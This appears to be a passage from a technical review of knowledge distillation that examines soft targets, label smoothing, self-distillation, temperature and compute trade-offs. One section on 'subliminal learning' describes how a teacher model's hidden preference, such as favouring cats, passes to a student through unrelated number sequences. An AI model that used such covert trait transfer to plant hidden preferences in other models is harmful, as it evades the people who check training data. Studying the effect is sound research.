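### Counting what a label reveals

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, turned the argument about resemblance into a count. They represent every example and every class as a point in space, and a soft label gives a class more probability the closer it is to the example. They measure a label's information by how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" it settles. With n examples spread evenly over k classes, the counts are

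one-hot labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

out of (n + k)(n + k − 1)(n + k − 2)/2 possible comparisons.

With 100 classes and one example per class, one-hot labels determine 0.5% of the comparisons and soft labels determine 25%. With 100 examples per class, the shares are 0.02% and 1%. Sucholutsky and colleagues predict that the advantage of soft labels fades when there are many examples per class, because both shares shrink at the same rate. In their simulations, a larger share helped recover the true distances more accurately.

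However, their formulas show only that the difference between the shares shrinks, and soft labels still settle about 50 times as many comparisons as one-hot labels in both cases. The count also ignores what a learner could work out by combining comparisons, so we can't use it to determine how many examples make one-hot labels good enough. And it assumes that the probabilities reflect real resemblances, which is what Hinton needs to establish.

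### Learning from outputs with no class meaning

As part of their 2025 work on "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a student on outputs that did not stand for classes. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that its training ignored. A student that learned only from the extra three classified more than 50% of test digits correctly, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

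Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Teacher and student started with identical random weights, and the teacher learned to classify digits. The student then trained on images of random noise to match the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs. Its training included no digits, digit labels or digit outputs from the teacher. Its average accuracy on real digits was 55%, compared with 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

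The effect depends on the shared starting weights. In a similar setup, Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) measured 75% accuracy with shared weights and 9.5% without them.

The student starts with the teacher's initial weights, so at first the two networks differ only by Δ, the change in the teacher's weights from learning digits. If Δ is small, their extra outputs on any input differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So even on random noise, matching the extra outputs tends to move the student in the direction the teacher moved when it learned digits. If the networks start with different weights, their outputs also differ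 for reasons unrelated to digits, and the argument fails.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, estimated that the extra outputs contain about 1.8 of the 3.3 bits of information needed to identify the digit in an image. They then trained a teacher at a learning rate high enough to move its weights far from their starting point. The teacher was still 95% accurate and its extra outputs still contained about 1.8 bits, but the student did no better than guessing.

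Soft outputs can therefore contain information about the teacher's weights that is unrelated to how similar the answers are, and a student may be unable to use it. Most distilled language models are smaller than their teachers, so they can't start from the same full set of weights. A student made by pruning its teacher could be an exception, because it inherits many of those weights.

Tokens sampled from a teacher can transfer such traits without soft targets. Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model with a hidden preference for cats to generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences named the cat as its favorite animal 91% of the time, compared with 3% for a student of an unbiased teacher.

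### The two-class objection

Distillation works even with two classes. A soft target is then just (p, 1 − p), with only one wrong answer, so ratios among wrong answers cannot explain the benefit. Zhao and Zhu mention this as a challenge to the idea that similarities between classes are vital. They cite *Subclass Distillation* (2020), in which Müller, Kornblith and Hinton merged ten categories of photograph into two. Distillation raised a small student's accuracy on the two-class task from 89.1% to 90.1%. For linear models, *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2019) proves that distillation learns extremely quickly in two-class problems.

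Hinton and his coauthors reply that distillation has less to transfer when there are few classes. The information about how the teacher generalizes grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the information in a one-hot label grows only with the logarithm of that number. To test this, Müller and colleagues made the teacher divide each of its two classes into five subclasses that it learned itself, and the student's gain rose from 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) also describes smaller gains as typical with two classes. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) proposes a method for improving the teacher's probabilities for alternative answers, but the method performed almost the same as ordinary distillation on some two-class language tasks.

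This reply explains the size of the gain but not why any gain remains. One reason could be less sampling noise. Another is that p varies between inputs, which gives the student information about the teacher even with two classes.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated the second possibility by using random labels. Their teacher, a logistic regression with 1,600 weights, memorized two-class labels for about 2,000 random inputs. The student trained on the teacher's logits for 80% of these inputs and then got at least 99% of the other labels right, although no pattern in the data could have predicted them. A one-hot label gives only the logit's sign, but the logit itself gives a linear equation in the teacher's weights, and about 1,600 such equations are enough to solve for all 1,600 weights.

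Reduced sampling noise can't explain this result, because the true probability of each label was 0.5 and the teacher's outputs were far from that. The student was learning the teacher's function, including facts that the teacher had only memorized.

The effect also appeared in GPT-2 models that sorted random number sequences into 1,000 random classes. A student trained on soft labels for 80% of the 6,000 sequences its teacher had memorized classified 65% of the rest correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Both models were pretrained, so shared starting weights may have helped. In separate tests on small networks with many classes, Behrens and Zdeborová found that zeroing the smallest entries of each soft label reduced accuracy on the held-out data, so even the smallest probabilities can carry useful information.

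The two-class objection therefore refutes the claim that soft targets work only through ratios among wrong answers. It is consistent with a broader version of dark knowledge, in which the teacher's confidence on each input also provides information about the function the teacher has learned.

### Why the idea changes in language

An image of a 2 has only one correct label, but a sentence can often continue correctly with any of several words. In the running example, when the corpus token after "I work at" is "restaurant", the other three words together have a true probability of 0.7. The ratios among their probabilities are facts about the language that a model could learn from enough text. Learning that "hospital" is four times as likely as "school" can therefore be described equally well as gaining dark knowledge or as removing sampling noise.

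The two explanations are easier to tell apart when one token is nearly certain. After "The capital of France is", a good teacher gives "Paris" almost all the probability, but it may still give "Lyon" far more than "carrot". The corpus might contain neither continuation. Because "Paris" is nearly certain, the soft target has very little sampling noise to remove, but the ratio between the probabilities of "Lyon" and "carrot" could still help a student learn that Lyon is a French city.

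Similarity is also less clearly defined for tokens than for digits. "She was born in" can continue with "Paris", "1987" or "a", as in "a small town". These tokens fit the same position but differ in meaning, and their probabilities depend partly on how common each one is. A student model therefore needs soft targets from many contexts to learn which words are related in meaning.

The two-class limit does not matter for a large vocabulary, but a soft target carries less independent information than the vocabulary's size suggests. A language model computes all its logits from one internal vector. According to Li and colleagues, this vector typically has 4,096 or 8,192 entries, while the vocabulary has 32,000 to more than 128,000 tokens. With a standard linear output layer, a few thousand suitable logits therefore determine the rest. These logits still carry far more information than a one-hot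 target, which needs only 17 bits to identify one token among 128,000.

### Predictions about temperature

If the small probabilities contain useful knowledge, a temperature above 1 should help by making them matter more in training. Hinton and colleagues worked out what happens at very high temperatures. Let z_v and y_v be the student's and teacher's logits for token v, each shifted so that its average over the N tokens is zero. The gradient is then approximately

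(z_v − y_v) / (Nτ²).

In the high-temperature limit, every logit counts equally, including those of tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Those logits may contain knowledge, but they may also be noisy, because the teacher's own training barely constrained them. The best temperature should therefore be above 1 but finite, and lower for students too small to match all of the teacher's logits. The digit experiments fit this prediction. Students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with 30 did best between 2.5 and 4.

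Because both models use the same temperature, a student that matches its teacher perfectly at τ = 5 also matches it at τ = 1. If the student can't match perfectly, the temperature determines which errors the loss penalizes most.

For language models, the sampling-noise explanation implies that a temperature of τ = 1 should work best when the teacher is accurate. Dark knowledge instead implies that a higher temperature should still help where the next token is nearly certain, and should matter less in open-ended contexts, where the alternatives already have substantial probability.

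A higher temperature should also make a student copy more of its teacher's faults. Behrens and Zdeborová saw this with small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Some teachers had memorized their training problems without learning the general rule. At τ = 10, their students copied them closely and also failed on new problems. At τ = 0.1, where the targets were almost one-hot, students with enough examples learned the rule.

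## The view that soft targets act as regularization

Removing sampling noise and passing on dark knowledge both depend on a teacher whose probabilities are informative. Soft targets might also help in a way that depends little on the quality of the teacher. A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probability of each recorded answer closer to 1, even when that answer was partly due to chance. It then does worse on new data. Techniques that limit this overfitting are called regularization. If soft targets work mainly as regularization, a teacher with uninformative probabilities should be almost as useful as a good one.

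### Label smoothing

The simplest soft target needs no teacher. Label smoothing, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues proposed for image networks in 2016, mixes the one-hot target with an even spread over all K possible answers:

t(v) = (1 − α) × [1 if v is the correct answer, otherwise 0] + α/K

In the running example, with "restaurant" as the corpus token and α = 0.1, the smoothed target is 0.925 for "restaurant" and 0.025 for each of the other three words. With a one-hot target, raising the logit for "restaurant" always lowers the loss. With the smoothed target, the gradient p(v) − t(v) reaches zero when that logit is log(0.925/0.025) ≈ 3.6 above the others, and raising it further increases the loss.

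Up to a constant, the label-smoothing loss is

(1 − α) × (corpus-token loss) + α × KL(u ‖ p),

where u gives every answer a probability of 1/K. This is the mixed loss for distillation, with u in place of the teacher's distribution. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisit Knowledge Distillation*, concluded from this that distillation is a learned form of label smoothing. They argued that its regularizing effect matters at least as much as any information about which classes are similar. The formula can't settle this, because it applies equally well to a teacher that has the true distribution. Their experiments are better evidence.

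### Bad teachers and hand-made targets

Yuan and colleagues trained a small image network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of target. One kind came from a teacher, the larger network ResNet18, that had made only one pass through the training data.

| Source of the soft target | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-hot labels) | – | 68.4% |
| Label smoothing | – | 69.3% |
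| ResNet18 after one pass | 15.5% | 70.7% |
| Hand-made distribution | 100% | 70.9% |
| A trained copy of the student | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| Fully trained ResNet18 | 75.9% | 71.1% |

The one-pass teacher was wrong about 85% of the time, but it provided about 85% of the gain from the fully trained teacher. Weak teachers also helped stronger students. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.3% with MobileNetV2 as its teacher.

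However, the bad teacher could mislead the student only slightly. *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, by a different group (Yuan, Shi and colleagues), later pointed out that these targets gave the true label a weight of 0.9 and the teacher's output a weight of 0.1. The correct class therefore kept a probability of at least 0.9 even when the teacher's top answer was wrong.

A soft target can also be informative when its top answer is usually wrong. A teacher with 15% accuracy is far better than chance if guessing would give 1%. Qin and colleagues' experiments had already shown that teachers from early in training can give very useful labels. *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* includes a more extreme case, in which teachers with less than 30% accuracy on ten categories of photograph produced students with 90% accuracy. According to that paper's theory, such labels work if the correct class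 is usually among the teacher's top few and no particular wrong class appears with it too often.

The hand-made distribution is stronger evidence for regularization because it contains no information about which classes are similar. The researchers gave the correct class 0.99, divided the rest equally, and applied a temperature of at least 20. At τ = 20, the correct class has a probability of only 1.6%, and the other 99 have about 1% each. But the student's outputs have the same temperature, so by Hinton's high-temperature formula, training pulls the student's logits toward those of the target, with the correct logit 9.2 above the rest and the other 99 equal. Training on this target gave 94% of the gain from a real teacher.

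These networks were trained for 200 passes over a dataset with 500 photographs per class, which gave them plenty of opportunity to overfit. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs, the hand-made distribution improved four networks by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

Other image experiments suggest that the teacher's information matters. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that training a teacher with label smoothing could make it more accurate but made its students worse. They think this happens because smoothing erases the differences among the teacher's logits for wrong answers. In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen and colleagues dispute that smoothing itself is harmful. They found that more accurate teachers gave better students with or without smoothing. On wildlife photographs, smoothing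 lowered a teacher's accuracy from 73.7% to 72.9%, and the accuracy of a student of the same size fell from 74.1% to 72.8%. Pure regularization would not predict either group's results.

### Sultan's comparison on language tasks

If distillation is a kind of label smoothing, it should make students less confident. Md Arafat Sultan tested this prediction on text in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023). Sultan explains that a uniform target always pulls the student toward higher entropy, while a teacher pulls it toward the teacher's own entropy, which may be lower.

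Sultan used a pretrained BERT as the teacher and the smaller, also pretrained DistilBERT as the student, and trained both further on four classification tasks. For each method and task, Sultan searched over learning rates, numbers of passes over the training data and values of α, with τ fixed at 1. The table gives the average entropy of the student's predictions on test data, in natural-log units.

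| Task | One-hot labels | Label smoothing | Distillation from BERT | Distillation from DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Is a film review positive? | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The maximum entropy with two classes is 0.69, so label smoothing left the student almost undecided about paraphrases. Distillation from BERT made the student more confident than one-hot labels did on every task. Average accuracy was 86.2% with either one-hot labels or label smoothing, and 86.9% with distillation from BERT. When Sultan instead used DistilBERT to teach BERT, entropy rose on three of the four tasks, but far less than with label smoothing.

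The accuracy differences are small and come from one random seed. The differences in confidence are much larger, and they rule out the idea that distillation works by making every student less certain. They don't rule out other kinds of regularization. DistilBERT did slightly better with a copy of itself as the teacher (87.1%) than with BERT, even though the copy had no more capacity than the student.

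### Models that teach copies of themselves

Self-distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier model with the same architecture, usually using the same data. Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues called the students "born-again networks" in 2018 and found that they often outperformed their teachers. A student can then serve as the teacher for another student, and accuracy can keep improving over several generations.

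This isn't proof of regularization, because a teacher's probabilities can be less noisy than one-hot labels even when the teacher is no larger than the student. But the theory of self-distillation does describe a real regularizing effect. In 2020 Hossein Mobahi and colleagues analyzed a model that fits its targets by squared error and pays a penalty for complicated functions. The fitted function can be split into independent patterns, or directions. A strong direction is one the model can fit at little cost in penalty, and a weak direction is expensive to fit. If a direction has strength d and the penalty has weight c, the model reproduces only a fraction

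d / (d + c)

of that direction in its targets. When the next model trains on this model's outputs, it shrinks every direction again. With a constant penalty of 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 90% of its size in each generation and one of strength 1 keeps 50%. By the fifth model, 59% of the strong direction remains but only 3% of the weak one.

Weak directions often contain a lot of noise, so shrinking them in the first few rounds can reduce overfitting. Further rounds also remove useful patterns, and the model eventually underfits. Keeping the original labels in the mixture prevents the directions from shrinking to zero. In the same example with α = 0.5, the two directions settle at 82% and 33% of their original size.

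In 2023, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues found that students exaggerated their teachers' confidence in experiments on images and text. In simple models, they traced this to gradient descent, which first learns the directions in which the data varies most. Distillation strengthens this tendency, which can also improve performance on new data. A student can therefore become more confident than its teacher even as distillation regularizes it. This would fit Sultan's results, in which students of a DistilBERT teacher were more confident than an ordinary DistilBERT on three of the four tasks.

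In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu explain self-distillation as regularization that depends on the teacher's knowledge of each example. They ran ten generations of self-distillation on CIFAR-100, and the teachers' predictions became less confident on average, while their confidence varied more between photographs. A single round with a higher teacher temperature then beat all ten generations. Above a temperature of about 2.5, the average entropy of the targets kept increasing, but the variation in confidence and the student's accuracy did not. They conclude that a teacher helps by smoothing ambiguous examples more than clear ones, which label smoothing can't do because it treats every example alike.

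### Replacing the teacher with a uniform distribution

A direct test of this view is to keep the distillation loss but remove the teacher's information. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) ran this test on images, audio and text in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They call their control "random control distillation", but its target is the uniform distribution, so it amounts to label smoothing.

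The text models were small GPTs that predicted the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing, using a vocabulary of 65 characters. Nano-GPT taught both a copy of itself and Pico-GPT, which is half as wide. The table gives test results averaged over ten runs with one teacher.

| Target | Nano-GPT loss | Nano-GPT accuracy | Pico-GPT loss | Pico-GPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus characters only | 1.559 | 57.4% | 1.473 | 57.1% |
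| Real teacher, α = 0.1 | 1.542 | 57.7% | 1.471 | 57.2% |
| Real teacher, α = 0.5 | 1.496 | 58.3% | 1.472 | 57.5% |
| Real teacher, α = 0.9 | 1.500 | 58.1% | 1.496 | 57.4% |
| Uniform, α = 0.1 | 1.507 | 57.6% | 1.483 | 57.1% |
| Uniform, α = 0.5 | 1.839 | 57.8% | 1.870 | 57.0% |
| Uniform, α = 0.9 | 2.995 | 57.0% | 3.017 | 56.1% |

For Nano-GPT, the best uniform target reduced the loss by 0.052, about 83% of the real teacher's 0.063 reduction, but it produced less than half of the teacher's gain in accuracy. For Pico-GPT, the uniform target increased the loss.

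Overfitting probably explains the difference. Training lasted 5,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 256 characters, or roughly 80 passes over the text. The Nano-GPT teacher had a loss of about 0.86 on its training text, while models of the same size had about 1.56 on new text. Pico-GPT did better on new text despite being smaller, which suggests that the larger model was overfitting more. The uniform target helped only the larger model, as we would expect if it acted as regularization.

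The real teacher also passed on its own behavior. Compared with the control models, Nano-GPT students were up to 10 percentage points more likely to repeat their teacher's wrong predictions, but only about 2 points more likely to repeat its correct ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward copying errors. Some of the imbalance is expected, because models that learn the right answers independently already agree on them. But a uniform target could not pass on a particular model's mistakes, because it contains no information about them.

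The relative contributions of regularization and transfer differed across the other datasets. On spoken commands, the best uniform target gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the best real teacher and 87.0% for one-hot labels. On ImageNet, the real teacher was clearly better, at 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for the uniform target and 68.0% for one-hot labels.

### Soft labels and nearest-neighbor language models

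A nearest-neighbor language model searches stored text for the contexts most similar to the current one, checks which tokens followed them, and mixes the resulting distribution with an ordinary model's prediction. This can lower perplexity even when the stored text is the model's own training text. One proposed explanation was that the search provides soft labels, which correct the overconfidence caused by one-hot training.

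Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested whether soft labels explain why nearest-neighbor search improves a language model's predictions. Adding the search to a 268-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. They reasoned that if soft labels explained the gain, soft labels from the model without search should help too. They trained a second model of the same design on those labels, but mixing the two models' predictions did not improve perplexity.

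This result counts against the idea that any soft label helps, but it is weaker evidence about distillation than it seems. Mixing two models helps most when they make different errors, and a student that imitates its teacher makes similar ones. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, mixing the first model with one trained separately on one-hot labels lowered perplexity to 18.94. The soft-label student may not have helped because it was too similar to its teacher. Xu and colleagues report only that the mixture did not help, so the experiment doesn't show whether soft labels improved the student on its own.

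### How much regularization can explain when each text appears once

Pretraining on a very large corpus differs from most of these experiments because the model may see each passage only about once. The loss on a new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is then a fair estimate of the loss on any new text from the same source, so there is almost no gap between training and test performance for regularization to close.

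Mixing in a uniform target can also raise perplexity. Suppose a student with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens learns its smoothed targets perfectly at α = 0.1. For all but very unlikely tokens, its probabilities are about 10% too low, so its perplexity is about 11% higher than it needs to be. When a model is overfitting, the benefit of lower confidence can outweigh this increase, but there is little overfitting in single-pass training. An accurate teacher avoids the increase because it spreads probability only where the next token is uncertain.

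Experiments on fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) also suggest that soft targets help more when the student is prone to overfit. In *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?*, Kobyzev, Jafari and colleagues (2023) compared distillation with label smoothing and hand-made targets on seven language tasks, with 30 passes over the data. A pretrained student averaged 79.8 with one-hot labels and 79.9 with distillation. The same network starting from random weights averaged 60.6 and 61.5, and a hand-made target gave about half of that gain, reaching 61.1. On a separate sentiment task, distillation made a statistically significant difference only for the student that started from random weights. Kobyzev and colleagues conclude that pretraining is a form of regularization, which leaves little for soft targets to add. They also note that distillation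 remains very important during pretraining, which suggests that it does something other than regularize there.

None of these experiments tested a uniform target in single-pass pretraining, so we can only infer the size of the effect there. It is probably small. Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter test model gained more than seven points from distillation while training on 500 billion tokens, or 250 per parameter. A model with so much text relative to its size has little opportunity to memorize it, so reduced overfitting is unlikely to explain most of that gain. Regularization should matter more when developers run short of text and train on the same passages many times.

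## How the gain depends on the amount and variety of training text

If regularization explains little of the gain in large-scale pretraining, the simplest explanation is that the teacher has trained more. According to Goyal and colleagues, teachers for models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 typically trained on much more text than their students. A soft target from such a teacher reflects text that the student never sees. On this view, soft targets only pass on what the student could have learned directly from the extra text, and the developers could instead have used the teacher's computing power to train the student for longer.

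The strongest version of this view comes from information theory. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on a set of data can add information about the data's source. A teacher's weights are computed from its training text, so its outputs can't contain information about the language that wasn't in that text or built into the teacher's design. Once the student has all the same text, soft targets should add nothing.

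However, this argument limits only the gain of an ideal learner, and a small network trained by gradient descent is far from ideal. After training on 50 billion tokens each, Lu and Liu's 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 9.1 on held-out text, while their 1.7-billion-parameter model had 12.1. The larger model had learned much more from the same amount of text, so its soft targets might help a smaller model learn things in the text that it would otherwise miss.

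### Teachers and students with the same text

To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They then trained students with 1 billion parameters on the same tokens, with and without soft targets.

The distilled student generally did better on standard tasks, including COPA and HellaSwag, which test common sense, and two sets of factual questions. It also did better on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short programming problems) when the models had 16 attempts at each problem. It did not do better on some tasks that required finding or copying information in the prompt. Extra teacher data therefore can't explain all of the usual gain, although the experiment doesn't show how much it does explain.

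Goyal and colleagues think most existing theory doesn't explain this result. They argue that Menon and colleagues' account needs a teacher with more data, and that the theory of noise in gradient descent doesn't show that, without such a teacher, distillation is faster than ordinary training. This leaves the implicit regularization that Mobahi, Nagarajan and their colleagues described, in which distillation shrinks the weak directions in the data or speeds up learning of the strong ones.

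But the student trained on 1,000 tokens of text per parameter, so there was little overfitting, and shrinking the weak directions could not have helped much by preventing it. Faster learning of the strong directions is a more plausible explanation because it doesn't depend on overfitting.

Goyal and colleagues may also have dismissed noise reduction too quickly. Menon and colleagues' bound depends on how close the teacher's probabilities are to the true ones, regardless of where the teacher learned them. *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (2022) argues that a teacher can in theory learn the true label distribution of the same data it later labels. A large teacher can combine evidence from many similar contexts, so its estimate at one position can be better than the single corpus token there, even if it trained on that token.

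Using a teacher no larger than its student is a stricter test, because the gain can't come from extra capacity in the teacher. Lu and Liu paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size and trained both on 50 billion tokens. The student's perplexity improved by 1.0% on held-out text from the same source and by 3.5% on other kinds of text. The teacher's training text came from the same pool as the student's but was not identical, so some of this gain could come from the extra data.

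Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, removed that possibility by giving every model the same 200 million tokens. Their best single 300-million-parameter model, trained with carefully tuned regularization, had a loss of 3.57. A fresh student of the same size, trained on a mixture of real text and text generated by that kind of model, reached about 3.43. This is also their estimate of the lowest loss a single model of any size could reach on this text with their ordinary recipe. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32, and a single student of the ensemble, also with 300 million parameters, reached 3.36.

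These students learned from sampled teacher tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure the advantage of soft targets over one-hot ones. It shows that a teacher can help without any extra text or, in the first case, any extra capacity. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. According to the theory, several features of the data may each be enough to predict most of it, and one network tends to learn only some of them. A student that starts from new random weights can learn its own features as well as those reflected in the teacher's outputs, so it comes to resemble an ensemble of the two.

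### How soft targets compare with more text

Training a student on more text can help it more than adding a teacher. Doubling the training text from 50 to 100 billion tokens lowered the perplexity of Lu and Liu's 1.7-billion-parameter model from 12.2 to 11.2, or about 8%. They also trained this model on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, some of which had 8 billion parameters or had trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest improvement from any teacher was 4.3%.

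Doubling the text raised average accuracy on 15 question-answering benchmarks from 40.1% to 41.9%, a relative gain of about 4.5%. The best teacher produced a similar gain of 4.3%, but it improved prediction of the corpus much less than doubling the text did.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied how this comparison changes with scale. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens from C4, a collection of English web pages. Teachers and students trained on different parts of the collection, so each student always had indirect access, through its teacher, to text it did not train on. The students learned from soft targets alone, at a temperature of 1.

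The researchers first trained six teachers, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and used them to teach students of different sizes at several fixed compute budgets. They then varied the teachers' sizes and training text while keeping the students' sizes and amounts of text fixed. In a third set of runs, they combined ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained each size on at least four different amounts of text. The formula they fitted to these results predicts a student's cross-entropy, usually to within about 1%.

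Distillation gave a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training when the student had a modest amount of text, but ordinary training always did at least as well once the student had enough. Larger students needed more text to reach that point. Ordinary training eventually produced better students than distillation unless the teacher was the best possible one, in which case the two methods eventually produced equally good students.

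Busbridge and colleagues explain that distillation changes how a student learns but not which functions its weights can represent. With enough text, ordinary training reaches the best of these functions, while pure distillation reaches it only if matching the teacher leads there. Menon and colleagues' bound predicts the same pattern.

The exact crossover points are less certain than the general pattern. Some of the comparisons for students with 1 to 30 billion parameters extrapolate to 16 trillion tokens, over 30 times the length of the longest training run. Busbridge and colleagues found that pure distillation did about as well as the best mixture with corpus tokens, but Lu and Liu usually found that a mixture did better, especially with weak teachers. A well-chosen mixture could therefore delay the point at which ordinary training catches up.

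These results don't directly contradict those of Goyal and colleagues, whose student still benefited from its teacher at a trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues compared cross-entropy, while Goyal and colleagues compared task scores, and Lu and Liu's results show that a teacher can affect the two quite differently.

### Four ways to count the teacher's cost

Whether distillation saves computing power depends on which of the teacher's costs count. Busbridge and colleagues approximate the total as

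C ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)(a D_S + 3b D_T).

Here N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher, D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on, and F(N) is the compute that a model of size N needs to process one token. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it because training also requires calculating gradients. The first term is the compute for training the student. Setting a to 1 adds the compute for producing soft targets for the student's text, and setting b to 1 adds the compute for training the teacher.

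The table applies this formula to the models in Goyal and colleagues' same-text experiment, assuming F(N) is proportional to N. One unit is the compute needed for the 1-billion-parameter student to process a trillion tokens once. The last column shows how much text the student could train on in the ordinary way with the same total compute.

| Teacher costs counted | When this applies | Total compute | Equivalent ordinary training |
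|---|---|---|---|
| None | The teacher exists and its outputs are already stored | 3 units | 1 trillion tokens |
| Producing soft targets | The teacher exists but must process the student's text | 11 units | 3.7 trillion tokens |
| Training the teacher | Developers train a teacher and store its outputs for many students | 27 units | 9 trillion tokens |
| Both | Developers train a teacher for one student | 35 units | 11.7 trillion tokens |

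Busbridge and colleagues calculated that if the teacher already exists, the best achievable distilled student has a lower cross-entropy than an ordinarily trained model at low compute budgets, but ordinary training catches up at larger ones. If the budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training gives a lower cross-entropy until the two methods converge at very large budgets. A developer who needs only one model and has no teacher is therefore better off training that model directly. Training a teacher can still make sense if the teacher will be used to train a family of models or is itself a product.

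The best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only the compute for producing soft targets counts, the best teacher is a relatively small model trained on a great deal of text, because it takes little compute to run. If only the teacher's training compute counts, the best teacher is a larger model trained on less text, with model size and amount of text balanced to reach a given cross-entropy with the least compute.

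Goyal and colleagues object that these comparisons don't reflect how developers work. They report that developers now save a teacher's outputs during its own training run and discard the early ones. Developers can also produce soft targets on cheap, unconnected processors that would be of little use for training a large model.

If the teacher's outputs are saved, the teacher doesn't have to process the text again, but the outputs have to be stored. Keeping 256 vocabulary entries for each of a trillion positions, at four bytes per entry, would take about a petabyte. The teacher also still has to be trained, so the objection holds only if the developer wanted the teacher anyway.

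Goyal and colleagues' other argument is stronger. They expect text to become scarcer than compute, in which case the most important comparison is between students trained on the same text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer who has already used all the good text can't use the teacher's 32 units of compute to train on 10.7 trillion new tokens instead.

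### Soft targets when text repeats

When new text runs out, developers can train on the same text several times. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026), Cai, Dong and colleagues compared soft targets with corpus tokens on both new and repeated text. Their student had 135 million parameters, and the teacher was an existing model with 1.7 billion. Every run processed 4.2 billion tokens, either all new or from 16 passes over the same 262 million.

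The researchers also varied weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls a model's weights toward zero. The table gives losses on held-out text in natural-log units. The soft-target figure in the last row is the average of two runs.

| Training text | Weight decay | Loss with corpus tokens | Loss with soft targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion new tokens | 0.1 | 3.154 | 3.137 | 0.017 |
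| 262 million tokens, 16 times | 0.1 | 3.337 | 3.202 | 0.135 |
| 262 million tokens, 16 times | 1.0 | 3.230 | 3.169 | 0.061 |

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, soft targets helped about eight times as much on repeated text as on new text. Stronger weight decay cut the gain on repeated text by more than half, which suggests that much of it came from preventing overfitting. But the remaining gain was still more than three times the gain on new text.

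This doesn't necessarily mean that soft targets do more than regularize and reduce noise. Cai and colleagues tested only two weight decays for ordinary training on repeated text, so a better setting might have reduced the gap further. The teacher had also trained on other text, which was more valuable to the student when the student had so little text of its own.

### Repeated contexts and new ones

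Two corpora of the same size can differ greatly in how often their contexts recur, and this affects one-hot and soft targets differently. When a context such as "I work at" recurs in many documents, its one-hot gradients average out to the gradient from the true distribution. If a context occurs only once, its one-hot gradient reflects only the single token that followed it.

Suppose a student keeps a separate table of probabilities for each context, every context has the same true distribution as "I work at", and the corpus has 1,000 training positions. If ten contexts occur 100 times each, one-hot targets give an expected squared distance from the truth of 0.70/100, or 0.007, per context. If 1,000 contexts occur once each, it is 0.70. The overconfident teacher's soft targets have a squared distance of 0.015 in both cases. One-hot targets are therefore more accurate than this teacher when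 each context occurs 100 times, but much less accurate when each occurs once.

If the amount of text is fixed, covering more contexts makes the estimate of each distribution worse under one-hot targets, because each context occurs fewer times. This student needs only one occurrence of each context when the targets are soft, as in Zhao and Zhu's analysis, so varied text is more valuable.

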